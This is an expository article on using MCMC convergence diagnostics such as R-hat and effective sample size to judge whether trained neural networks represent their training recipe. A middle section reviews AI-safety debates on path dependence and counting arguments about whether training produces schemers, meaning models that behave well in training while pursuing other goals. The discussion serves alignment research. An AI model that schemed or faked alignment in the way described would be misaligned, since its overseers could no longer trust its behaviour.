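# Using convergence diagnostics from Bayesian sampling to judge what neural network training found

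## Sampling, training and the failures that diagnostics look for

Convergence diagnostics are checks that statisticians apply to the output of a random simulation to judge whether it has run long enough and explored widely enough to give trustworthy results. Most of them come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for drawing samples from probability distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. Neural network training is also a random process. It starts from arbitrary weights and stops after a finite number of steps, and repeating it with different random choices produces a different network. The same checks might therefore show whether a trained network is a representative result of its training recipe or just one of several quite different solutions. Whether they can depends largely on how similar sampling and training are, and the two differ greatly in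 some respects.

### Drawing samples with a random walk

Geyer, in *Introduction to MCMC*, traces Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to Los Alamos, where Metropolis and colleagues simulated a liquid in equilibrium with its gas in 1953. They realized that they could use any Markov chain with the same equilibrium, instead of imitating the real motion of the molecules until the system settled down. A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Statisticians mostly took up the idea after 1990, because it let them work with the posterior, the distribution over a model's parameters given a prior and some data. They can usually compute the height of a posterior at any point, up to an unknown constant factor, but they have no direct way to draw samples from it.

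The simplest version is random-walk Metropolis. From the current point $x$, the program proposes a new point $x'$ by adding a little normally distributed noise. It then computes the ratio $\pi(x')/\pi(x)$, where $\pi$ is the target distribution, which the sampler is meant to draw from. The unknown normalizing constant of $\pi$ cancels in this ratio. If the ratio is at least 1, the chain moves to $x'$. If the ratio is smaller, the chain moves with probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays at $x$. When it stays, the current point counts again as a draw. The chain visits each region in proportion to its probability if it runs for long enough.

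"Long enough" can be very long. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk*, study a one-dimensional target made of two equal humps, centred at −1 and 1:

$$\pi = \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(-1,\sigma^2) + \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2)$$

A chain that starts at −1 and takes steps about $\sigma$ long, the size that suits a single hump, has to cross the middle to reach the right-hand hump. The density in the middle is roughly $2e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$ times its height at the peaks. For $\sigma = 0.5$ this ratio is about 0.27, and the chain crosses often. For $\sigma = 0.2$ it is about 7 in a million. For $\sigma = 0.1$ it is about $4\times10^{-22}$, and no feasible run will include a crossing, so the draws average about −1 although the true mean is 0.

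A more sophisticated sampler does not necessarily help. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the current point a random momentum and moves it along the path a frictionless ball would follow over a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high probability. In many dimensions this is much faster than a plain random walk. But Mangoubi and colleagues proved that on the two humps, with the natural tuning, the speeds of both methods fall in proportion to $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$ as $\sigma$ shrinks, because the slope inside one valley gives no information about the other.

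The example also shows that the word "mode" is ambiguous. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) defines a mode as a well-separated region that a chain does not leave within a feasible run. By that definition, the target with $\sigma = 0.5$ has two peaks but one mode, while the target with $\sigma = 0.1$ has two modes. The number of modes therefore depends on the sampler and the computing budget as well as on the distribution.

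### Three failures

The same two humps produce all three of the failures that matter here, depending on their width and on where the chains start.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and one chain started on each side, each chain looks settled by itself, but the two never overlap. This failure, caused by having several modes, is the easiest to catch because a plot of both chains together shows it. In *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Roy (2019) ran four chains of 30,000 steps on a target with six modes, two started from one mode and two from another, and the chains formed two clusters.

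If the humps are wide enough for the chain to cross between them occasionally, it will eventually cover both, but it will mix slowly, meaning that successive draws are so alike that a long run carries little information. In *The Traceplot Thickens* (2024), seven chains of 2,000 steps each, started at points from −6 to 6, sampled a distribution with humps at −3 and 3. With the worse of two samplers, the 14,000 draws had an effective sample size of about 127, so they carried about as much information as 127 independent draws.

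A chain can mix slowly even when its target distribution has only one peak. In Geyer's example, each value is 0.99 times the last one plus noise, and 10,000 draws are about as informative as 50 independent ones. In a worse case, Roy sampled an exponential distribution with a proposal that concentrated too heavily near zero. After more than 300,000 steps, the estimated mean was 0.778, while the true value was 1. A 1,000-step run of the same sampler had passed two standard convergence tests.

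The third failure is false convergence. If both chains in the $\sigma = 0.1$ example start on the left, they agree with each other, move freely and look healthy, but they miss half the distribution. Geyer calls this pseudo-convergence: the chain has in effect converged to the target restricted to the part where it began. When Roy started all four chains in the same mode of a six-mode target, R-hat, a statistic that is near 1 when chains agree, fell below the usual cutoff of 1.1 within 3,000 steps. Only a check that compared the draws with the target density exposed the problem, estimating that the chains had missed 88% of the distribution. That check relies on numerical integration, so it can't be used in high dimensions, and therefore can't be used for neural networks.

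The first two failures are hard to tell apart using a single number. Gu and colleagues point out that a large R-hat can mean that chains have settled in different modes, that a few straggling chains have become isolated, or that every chain is mixing badly on a target with one mode. The third failure is worse because the draws contain no sign of it.

### What practitioners do about it

Margossian and Gelman (2023) describe the usual routine in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* The user runs at least three chains from different starting points and discards roughly the first half of each as warmup, during which the sampler tunes itself and the influence of the starting point fades. The user then checks that the chains agree, by eye and with R-hat, and only after that checks whether the effective sample size is large enough for the purpose. *Rank-normalization,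 folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) is stricter and recommends at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400.

The visual check uses a trace plot, which shows the value of one quantity at every step of the chain. According to Roy, flat stretches mean the chain is stuck, and a visible trend or a change in spread means it has not settled. A good plot is traditionally said to look like a hairy caterpillar. Plotting several chains together matters because two chains can each look stationary while in different regions, as Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*.

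Checking convergence can take more draws than estimating a quantity. Margossian and Gelman fitted a model of an influenza outbreak at a boarding school five times, using four chains and keeping 1,000 draws per chain. R-hat was 1.00 every time. With only ten kept draws per chain, the estimated recovery time hardly changed (between 1.79 and 1.86 days, compared with 1.85), but R-hat ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. Such statistics will probably be similarly noisy when applied to a handful of training runs.

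Geyer rejects a good part of this routine. Agreement between chains is reassuring only if each region where a chain can get stuck had at least one chain start in it, and someone who knows the target only through the sampler's output cannot arrange that. In that situation he calls comparing multiple starts "worse than useless", because it creates false confidence, and he recommends one very long run instead. He also thinks warmup is unnecessary if the chain starts somewhere sensible. His argument undermines the inference from agreement between chains, which is the one people would most like to make about neural networks, but leaves disagreement just as informative.

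### What training does instead

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how badly the outputs fit the data. At each training step, the program takes a small batch of data, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. The learning rate, which usually follows a preset schedule, controls that distance.

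van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give a sense of the scale. They trained small language models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, on a 300-billion-token collection of English text. Each run took 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 text sequences. Along the way the program saved 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights as they stood at a given step. The data, architecture, optimizer and schedule make up the recipe, and these stayed the same across all the runs of a given size. Only the seed changed, the number that sets the random choices: here the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Counting the runs that already existed, there are ten for each of five model sizes.

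The link to sampling is closer than it looks. For a classifier trained on the standard cross-entropy loss, the total loss $L(w)$ on data $D$ is exactly the negative log-likelihood of the weights $w$, so with a prior $p(w)$ the posterior is

$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\,e^{-L(w)}.$$

Training and sampling can therefore work on the same landscape. A Bayesian neural network is represented by this posterior instead of by a single setting of the weights, so it requires many draws from across the posterior. Ordinary training goes downhill, stops, and produces one network. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, falls between the two. It adds random noise, matched to the step size, to small-batch gradient steps, and as the steps shrink, the path approximates draws from the posterior.

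Geyer remarks that most programs that repeatedly make a random change to their own state can count as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), provided that "state" includes everything the program carries forward. Ordinary training meets this condition if the state includes the optimizer's running averages, the step number and the position in the data. But training has no target distribution, because nobody designed its steps to visit weights in proportion to a chosen probability. The learning rate schedule also changes the rule of movement during the run. Geyer's remedy of running longer does not carry over well either, since lengthening the schedule changes the training procedure.

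### Weights and functions

One further complication has no counterpart in the two-hump example. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = v_1\tanh(a_1x) + v_2\tanh(a_2x)$$

If the two units have $(a_1, v_1) = (1, 2)$ and $(a_2, v_2) = (3, -1)$, swapping them moves the network a distance of about 5 in weight space, which describes a network by its parameters. The swap doesn't move the network in function space, which describes it by the outputs it gives to inputs, because the sum is the same in either order. This property is called permutation symmetry. The point halfway between the two copies in weight space gives a different function. At $x = 1$, both copies output about 0.53, while the midpoint outputs about 0.96. Every solution of a network with $h$ interchangeable hidden units in one layer has up to $h!$ such copies, and a sampler that works in weight space treats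 them as separate points.

Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, saw the effect of this in a network with two inputs, two hidden units and nine weights. For one of the weights, one chain settled near 8 and another near −8, and both stayed there for the rest of a 110,000-step run. They also trained the network repeatedly by gradient descent until they had 1,000 solutions. The values of another weight fell into two clusters, roughly mirror images around zero, and a chain they ran for comparison stayed inside one of them. So the chain sampled a region that training also found, at least in this tiny case. However, the group kept only solutions with more than 85% accuracy on test data, so the clusters describe good training outcomes and possibly not typical ones.

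Relabelled copies don't explain all such disagreement. When Papamarkou and colleagues compared the predictions of two HMC chains for the same small network, each chain had recovered about half of the correct pattern, but not the same half, and its predictions for the rest were uncertain. Margossian and Gelman argue that the goal with a Bayesian neural network is to summarize the predictions, and that the weights are only a means to them.

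The table pairs the main ideas of sampling with their nearest relatives in training.

| Sampling | Nearest counterpart in training | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | No agreed counterpart | **Doubtful.** The user of a sampler specifies the target; a recipe only implies some spread of networks |
| Chain | Run | Fair. Both are random paths from a starting point, but a run heads downhill and its step size follows a schedule |
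| Starting point | Initialization | Fair. Statisticians spread starting points out on purpose; a recipe draws all its initial weights from one fixed distribution |
| Mode | Region of low loss around a solution | Fair, if relabelled copies count as one |
| Draw | Checkpoint within a run | **Doubtful.** Neighbouring checkpoints are closely related, and earlier ones come from a network that is still learning |
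| Draw | Final network of a run | **Doubtful.** Networks from separate seeds are independent draws from whatever the recipe produces, which need not be the posterior |

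## What a trained network could be representative of

Ordinary training has no stated target distribution, so calling a trained network "representative" means little without specifying the distribution it should represent. Three candidates are plausible, and the same network can be typical of one but very atypical of another. Some long-running arguments about AI risk depend on which one people have in mind.

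### Three candidate targets

The most familiar candidate is the posterior, which has a formula but is hard to sample from. Another is the seed distribution, the distribution of final networks that the training recipe produces when only the seed changes. It has no formula, but each training run with a fresh seed gives one exact, independent draw from it.

The remaining candidate is the low-loss set, meaning all networks whose training loss falls below some threshold. This set doesn't come with a distribution, so anyone who claims that "most" low-loss networks do something has to choose a way of counting them, for example by volume in weight space or by the number of distinct functions. The dispute over counting arguments below shows how much this choice matters.

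An invented example shows how much the candidates can differ. Suppose a recipe with 10,000 training examples can end in either of two solutions, A and B, with equal volumes in weight space. The average loss per example is 0.0100 everywhere in A and 0.0103 everywhere in B, a gap few people would notice on a training curve. But the posterior depends on the total loss, which is 100 for A and 103 for B. With a flat prior, B has $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ times the probability of A. Suppose also that 90% of random initial weights lie on slopes that lead down to B.

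| Target | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 95% | 5% |
| Seed distribution | 10% | 90% |
| Low-loss set by volume, threshold 0.0105 | 50% | 50% |
| Low-loss set by volume, threshold 0.0102 | 100% | 0% |

This recipe produces a type B network 90% of the time, but type B has a probability of only 5% under the posterior. Training more networks would not reveal this mismatch, because extra runs only make the estimate of the 90% more precise.

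A solution that is typical under the posterior also may not be the one that fits the data best. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes what AI systems learn, reviews a theory of Bayesian inference in which a simpler, less accurate solution can be favored over a more accurate but more complex one. The paper treats this as a danger for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because the simple solution may be a poor stand-in for a complicated set of human values.

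### Does SGD sample from the posterior?

The choice between the posterior and the seed distribution would hardly matter if the two were nearly the same. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known evidence that they are. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the small-batch training procedure described earlier. The paper compares the two distributions in function space, where relabelled copies of a network count as one.

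Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 further images. That leaves $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions that make no training errors. They trained a million networks from fresh random weights, stopped each after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each function came up. For the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches a Bayesian neural network when its layers are infinitely wide.

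The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the SGD networks and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each distribution. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other architectures, for film reviews and pictures of clothing, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that a network's bias toward functions that generalize well is mostly present before training, in how random weights map to functions.

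For most of the common functions, the two probabilities agreed to within a factor of ten. That is impressive given an average probability of $10^{-30}$ per function, but it would be a poor result for a sampler. In the two-solution example, an error of that size could turn a 5% share into 50%. The seed distribution also shifted with settings that do not appear in the posterior, such as batch size. With the Adam optimizer, the average test error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32 and 2.67% at 512.

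The agreement broke down when they randomized 20% of the training labels. Functions that appeared in both samples held 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the probability under SGD, so about three quarters of the training runs ended in functions that never appeared among the posterior draws. The average error also differed, at 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior, so chance alone doesn't explain the poor overlap, as it could for two finite samples from the same distribution over very many functions. This is a real counterpart to solution B, because most runs landed where the posterior has little weight.

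Mingard and colleagues' explanation fits both results. A function's posterior probability reflects how much of weight space implements it, while its probability under SGD reflects how many starting points lead to it. If the volumes of weight space that implement different functions differ by many orders of magnitude, the larger regions will usually also attract more starting points, whatever the details of the optimizer. Noisy labels shrink these differences in volume, and the details of the optimizer then determine which function training finds.

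The experiment would count two networks as the same function if they agreed on 100 ordinary digits, even though they may still disagree about unusual inputs. The group could not measure finer distinctions directly, because doubling the number of test images would require roughly squaring the number of trained networks.

### When a single run samples

A different line of theory concerns the weights that one long run visits near a solution. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show that SGD with a constant learning rate can visit weights nearly in proportion to the posterior. SGD first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, because each small batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. This bouncing has a stationary distribution, and a suitable learning rate brings that distribution close to the posterior.

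Their proof rests on four assumptions:

- The gradient noise follows a normal distribution.
- The covariance of the noise stays the same throughout the region that the run explores.
- The steps are small enough for a continuous-time equation to describe them.
- The run stays in a region around one minimum where the loss is close to quadratic.

With a single weight $w$ and average loss $\tfrac12 a w^2$, the calculation is short. If $b^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise from one example, $S$ the batch size and $\epsilon$ the learning rate, the weight settles into a bell curve with variance

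$$\frac{\epsilon\, b^2}{2Sa}.$$

The posterior from $N$ examples has variance $1/(Na)$. The two match exactly when $\epsilon = 2S/(Nb^2)$.

With more weights, all of them must share one learning rate. Take $N = 10{,}000$, $S = 100$ and two weights whose noise variances are 1 and 4. Matching the posterior variance takes a learning rate of 0.02 for the first weight and 0.005 for the second. The best compromise, by the formula of Mandt and colleagues, is 0.008, which gives the first weight 0.4 times its posterior variance and the second 1.6 times. Getting the exact posterior requires multiplying each gradient by a matrix proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance. The size of that matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so this is impractical for large networks.

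The theory closely matches the paper's linear and logistic regression examples. For neural networks, the fourth assumption is the most restrictive. The time a run takes to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it, as with the two humps in the previous section. Even a perfect match would therefore cover only one valley and leave unknown how much of the posterior lies in the others. Mandt and colleagues also note that their assumptions often fail during the initial search for an optimum, which determines which valley the run enters. Most training recipes also shrink the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the bouncing that the result depends on.

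Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the noise in small networks trained on standard image collections. The rank of the noise's covariance matrix was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so nearly every direction had almost no noise. Mandt and colleagues had assumed full rank, and suggested adding a little artificial noise where that assumption fails. They had also assumed constant covariance, which the measurements roughly support, since the spectrum of the noise looked almost the same 20%, 40% and 100% of the way through training.

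Uneven noise changes where a run spends its time. Chaudhari and Soatto write the long-run distribution of SGD as

$$\rho(w) \propto e^{-\beta \Phi(w)},$$

where $\beta$ rises with the batch size and falls with the learning rate. They prove that $\Phi$ equals the training loss if and only if the noise is the same in every direction. Otherwise the most likely weights are not at the minima of the loss, and the run tends to circulate in closed loops instead of jittering around a point. To look for such loops they trained a small network for 100,000 passes through the data. They discarded the first 1,000 passes and found slow periodic components in the rest, along with correlations between weights that were very far apart in time. Their proof also has its assumptions, notably that a unique long-run distribution exists and that the circulating part of the motion neither piles up probability anywhere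 nor drains it.

These results are consistent with the digit experiment. Chaudhari and Soatto describe where one run ends up in weight space after a very long time, whereas Mingard and colleagues stopped their runs early and recorded only 100 yes-or-no answers per network. Weights can circulate without changing any of those answers. But the noise results show that a levelled-off loss is not enough reason to treat late checkpoints from an ordinary run as posterior draws.

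Large networks can fit their data perfectly at whole curves and surfaces of solutions, and a run with a little noise can drift along these while its loss stays at practically zero. The newest analysis, Larsson's (2026) *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, works out where such a run should drift. For example, with two weights, the loss $x^4y^2$ is zero along both axes. One unit from the origin, the loss stays below 0.0001 within 0.1 of the $y$-axis but only within 0.01 of the $x$-axis. A run that starts on the $x$-axis, where the low-loss region is narrower, wanders until it reaches the origin, then moves along the $y$-axis and never goes back. In general, the drift leads towards solutions with a wider region of low loss around them, which have a lower local learning coefficient.

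This resembles the posterior, which in the same theory concentrates around the roomiest solutions as data accumulate. But the posterior covers all solutions, while Larsson's process ends at the roomiest one it can reach from its starting point without leaving the zero-loss set. Two seeds that arrive on disconnected pieces of that set would therefore stay on separate pieces. The analysis assumes equal noise in every direction, contrary to what Chaudhari and Soatto found. It also assumes a smooth kind of loss function that excludes many common networks, and it identifies the limiting motion without proving that the noisy process converges to it.

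It is not yet known in theory which solution training selects. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists as a central open question whether the Bayesian account predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. He also poses a smaller version as an open problem. Small networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group build their answers from some of the group's irreducible representations, its basic algebraic building blocks, and which ones they use varies with the seed. The problem is to derive the probability of each selection, which nobody has yet done even for a network with one hidden layer.

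### Path dependence

People who worry about advanced AI have argued about the same choice in other terms. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training process. If path dependence is high, what the network learns early constrains what it learns later, and small changes to the training procedure can change how the final model behaves in unfamiliar situations. If it is low, later learning overwrites chance differences from early in training, and one can predict the outcome from a prior and the data without following the training steps.

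The posterior, or something like it, would therefore be a useful guide to the seed distribution if path dependence is low. If it is high, only the runs themselves would show what the recipe produces. Hebbar and Hubinger conclude that high path dependence would make it worthwhile to inspect a model halfway through training, because what one found would probably persist. Two laboratories following nearly the same recipe could also end up with models that differ in how safe they are. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger estimates the likelihood that training produces a deceptive model separately for high and low path dependence, because he finds the evidence on how training selects its solutions too limited to choose between them.

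The concept combines several properties that need not coincide, as Hebbar and Hubinger acknowledge. Two matter especially here: whether runs agree with each other, and whether a prior and the data predict the result. Suppose the recipe in the invented example produced A in 95% of runs and B in 5%. These rates would match the posterior exactly, although the seeds would sometimes disagree. If the recipe produced B every time, the runs would all agree but would be unrepresentative of the posterior. Comparing seeds therefore measures whether runs agree, but not whether the prior and the data predict the result.

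Hebbar and Hubinger took no position on whether training has high or low path dependence. One commenter on their post objected that there is probably no single answer, since some training procedures are sensitive to the path and others are not. The commenter added that low path dependence is much harder to demonstrate than to refute, because demonstrating it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs, while one clear difference is enough to refute it. Geyer similarly warned that agreement between chains does not prove they have converged.

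Experimenters can also vary the path deliberately. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes three tasks in which physicists induced two kinds of learning. In the first kind, test performance improved steadily along with training performance. In the second, known as grokking, the network generalized only after a long period of apparent overfitting. As the title suggests, the networks ended up with the same features in different internal forms, so whether the path mattered depends partly on whether one compares the features or their encodings.

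### Counting arguments

The low-loss set matters most in arguments about scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training only because good behavior serves some other goal it will pursue later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a counting argument for expecting schemers. On this argument, a model that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to earn it. The models that do well in training therefore include "more" schemers, so other things equal, training should tend to produce one.

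*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody, which argues that training should produce networks that merely memorize their training data, because they outnumber networks that generalize. A network that generalizes must compute a specific function, while a memorizer may do anything on other inputs. The paper's example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. Networks trained on such problems do generalize, even though about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit those 992 problems perfectly and the share of them that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute.

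Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These "poisoned" networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new data. They lay close in weight space to the good networks that SGD reaches, yet ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD is nothing like picking at random from the functions that fit, and that being able to list outcomes doesn't justify assigning them equal probability. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

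Their critics accepted the point about functions but denied that it refutes the argument. They said the parody should count settings of the weights instead. A simple function is implemented by far more settings than a complex one, so in their view this count correctly predicts generalization. Mingard and colleagues' finding that random weights strongly favor low-error functions supports this part of the reply. A defender can then say that even after weighting by simplicity, most well-fitting solutions have goals other than the intended ones. A sceptic in the discussion answered that this conclusion depends entirely on the weighting, so the counting adds nothing. He pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level had learned just to go right. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes was enough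 to correct this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

The two sides use different targets. The parody weighs every function in the low-loss set equally. The repaired argument weighs functions by how many weight settings implement them, which amounts to using a posterior. But whether training will produce a schemer is a question about the seed distribution. Evidence that SGD resembles a posterior sampler on even and odd digits helps connect the posterior to the seed distribution, but only for coarse behavior on ordinary inputs. Scheming would appear on rare inputs, where networks that look identical on a test set can differ.

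A later essay, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure. A critic replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The author answered that most possible DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author still allows that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how people train these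 systems.

Unlike the chord puzzle, a training recipe specifies the procedure, so anyone who can afford to train a network repeatedly can rerun the recipe and see what comes out. This does not help with the systems the argument is about, because nobody has built them yet.

Carlsmith also considers arguments about the path that SGD takes. These may be irrelevant if SGD in effect selects directly among the finished kinds of model. Path dependence would then be low, and a count or a simplicity measure over finished models would bear directly on the outcome.

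### Does only the deployed model matter?

A practical engineer might dismiss the whole question because users only use one network, so what another seed would have produced doesn't matter to them. If the network correctly answers 99% of a random sample of their queries, that is a fact about that network, and training other networks can't strengthen or weaken it.

The objection holds for direct measurements but not for claims about the recipe, such as "this training method produces honest models", because one network is a single sample from the seed distribution. It also fails for the next version of the same product. Suppose a company trains the invented recipe once, happens to get A, tests it thoroughly and ships it. When the company retrains with a new seed, it will get B nine times out of ten, and the old tests will not have covered B. A second laboratory that copies the recipe and cites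 the first one's safety tests has the same problem.

Other runs can even bear on the deployed network itself when the tests are imperfect. Suppose that A always passes a safety test and that B, the worse solution, passes half the time. The shipped network has passed. Without knowing the recipe, one might feel reassured. But 90% of runs produce B, so the probability that the network is B is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 82\%.$$

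The seed distribution is the prior here for whatever the test doesn't detect. With a better test that B always failed, the other runs would be irrelevant again.

Some claims are about neither one network nor one recipe. A regulator who approves any model that scores above a threshold on a benchmark is making a claim about every such model, no matter who trained it or how. The low-loss set is the right target for that claim. It doesn't matter how the set is counted, because a single poisoned network that passes the benchmark and fails elsewhere refutes the claim, even if ordinary training would almost never produce one.

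## Comparing variation between runs with variation within runs

Claims about a training recipe depend on how much its runs differ, and that difference has to be judged against the variation within each run. Scores of 71% and 74% from two networks are clearly different if each score is repeatable to a tenth of a point, but not if trivial changes would move each score by five points. Statisticians have the same problem with sampling chains, and their standard diagnostic is R-hat, which compares the spread of all the chains pooled with the spread within each chain.

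### How R-hat works

Take $M$ chains with $N$ draws each of a single quantity $\theta$. The within-chain variance $W$ is the average of the chains' own sample variances $s_m^2$:

$$W = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m^2$$

The between-chain variance $B$ measures how far the chain means $\bar\theta_m$ lie from the overall mean $\bar\theta$:

$$B = \frac{N}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\bar\theta_m-\bar\theta\right)^2$$

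The factor $N$ puts $B$ on the same scale as $W$. The mean of $N$ independent draws has $1/N$ of the variance of one draw, so if every chain draws independently from the same distribution, $B$ and $W$ both estimate that distribution's variance.

The pooled estimate $V$ combines the two:

$$V = \frac{N-1}{N}W + \frac{B}{N} = W + \frac{B-W}{N}$$

The right-hand form is easier to interpret. $B/N$ is the observed variance of the chain means. Part of it, $W/N$, is just noise, because each mean comes from a limited number of draws. Subtracting the noise leaves the real disagreement between chains, and $V$ adds that to $W$. R-hat is then

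$$\hat R = \sqrt{V/W}.$$

In the two-hump example with $\sigma = 0.1$ and one chain stuck on each side, $W$ is 0.01 and the chain means are −1 and 1. Those means have a sample variance of 2, so $V$ is about 2.01 and R-hat is about 14. If both chains are stuck on the left, $V$ and $W$ are nearly equal, so R-hat is about 1 despite the false convergence.

### Chains that fool it

R-hat compares means, so it can miss differences between chains that leave their means equal. The standard fixes all transform the draws before applying the same formula.

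Splitting each chain in half makes R-hat sensitive to drift. Suppose two chains both climb steadily from 0 to 1. They have the same mean and the same spread, so R-hat is 1 although neither has settled. If the halves are treated as four separate chains, the first halves have a mean of 0.25 and the second halves a mean of 0.75, and R-hat rises to about 2.2.

Folding replaces each draw with its distance from the median of all the draws, which lets R-hat detect chains with unequal spread. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws and gave one of them a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails. In 1,000 repetitions, the older split R-hat always stayed well under 1.1. After folding, the chain with the smaller variance has a smaller mean distance (about 0.46, against 0.80 for the others), and R-hat rises to roughly 1.04.

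Rank-normalization deals with heavy tails. In another of their simulations the target was a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional enormous values and has no finite variance, and they shifted one chain of the four by two units. The extreme draws inflated $W$ so much that R-hat came out very close to 1. The repair replaces each draw by its rank $r$ among all $S$ draws and converts the rank into a value from a normal distribution:

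$$z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r-3/8}{S-1/4}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve. Vehtari and colleagues compute R-hat on the rank-normalized draws and again on the folded ones, and report the larger value.

Another advantage of ranks for comparing networks is that R-hat is the same for a loss and its logarithm. But ranks discard the size of an outlier. If all the networks from one run have the highest scores, rank-normalized R-hat is the same whether they lead by a little or a lot.

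Moins and colleagues showed that even this version can fail. They mixed three chains from an exponential distribution with one from a uniform distribution, chosen so that all four had the same mean and the same average distance from the median. Neither the original nor the rank-normalized R-hat registered a problem. Their local version picks a value $x$ and replaces each draw by 1 if it is at most $x$ and by 0 otherwise. If $F_j(x)$ is the probability that a draw from chain $j$ is at most $x$, then for $m$ chains

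$$R(x) = \sqrt{1+\frac{\sum_{j<k}\left(F_j(x)-F_k(x)\right)^2}{m\sum_j F_j(x)\left(1-F_j(x)\right)}}.$$

This equals 1 at every $x$ only if all the chains have the same distribution. Moins and colleagues report the largest value over all $x$, which revealed the mismatch in their example.

All of these versions look at one quantity at a time. Two chains can match on each of two quantities and still differ in how the quantities are related. Moins and colleagues simulated two such chains, one with a correlation of 0.9 between the quantities and one with none. An older R-hat designed for several quantities at once mostly came out between 1 and 1.01. Two networks could similarly have equal scores on two tests but differ in how their failures on the two tests coincide.

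### How close to 1 is close enough

R-hat has a simple meaning when each chain has many draws. Let $s$ be the share of the total variance that lies between chains. Then $W/V = 1-s$, and

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}, \qquad s = 1-\frac{1}{\hat R^2}.$$

An R-hat of 1.01 therefore allows about 2% of the variance to lie between chains, an R-hat of 1.1 allows about 17%, and an R-hat of 1.41 allows half. Because R-hat can look close to 1 even when this share is large, the share is probably the better number to report for networks.

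Gelman and Rubin, who introduced R-hat in 1992, used the 1.1 cutoff. They interpreted R-hat as the factor by which the spread might still shrink if the chains ran longer, so at 1.1 it could shrink only a little more. Vehtari and colleagues found that this interpretation does not hold in general. Early in a simulation, all the chains can move towards the middle of the distribution before spreading out again, so R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before they have converged. R-hat dipped below a cutoff of 1.01 prematurely much less often.

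Their other two recommendations, at least four chains and an effective sample size above 400, are connected. For one chain with correlation $\rho_t$ between draws $t$ steps apart, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+2\sum_{t\ge1}\rho_t}.$$

In Geyer's example of slow mixing, the denominator is 199, so 10,000 draws were equivalent to only about 50 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues trust R-hat only if the effective sample size is at least 50 for each half-chain, or 400 in total for four chains cut in half. Their calculation of effective sample size also includes the disagreement between chains, so if the chains are stuck in separate modes, the result falls to about the number of modes found, however long the chains are.

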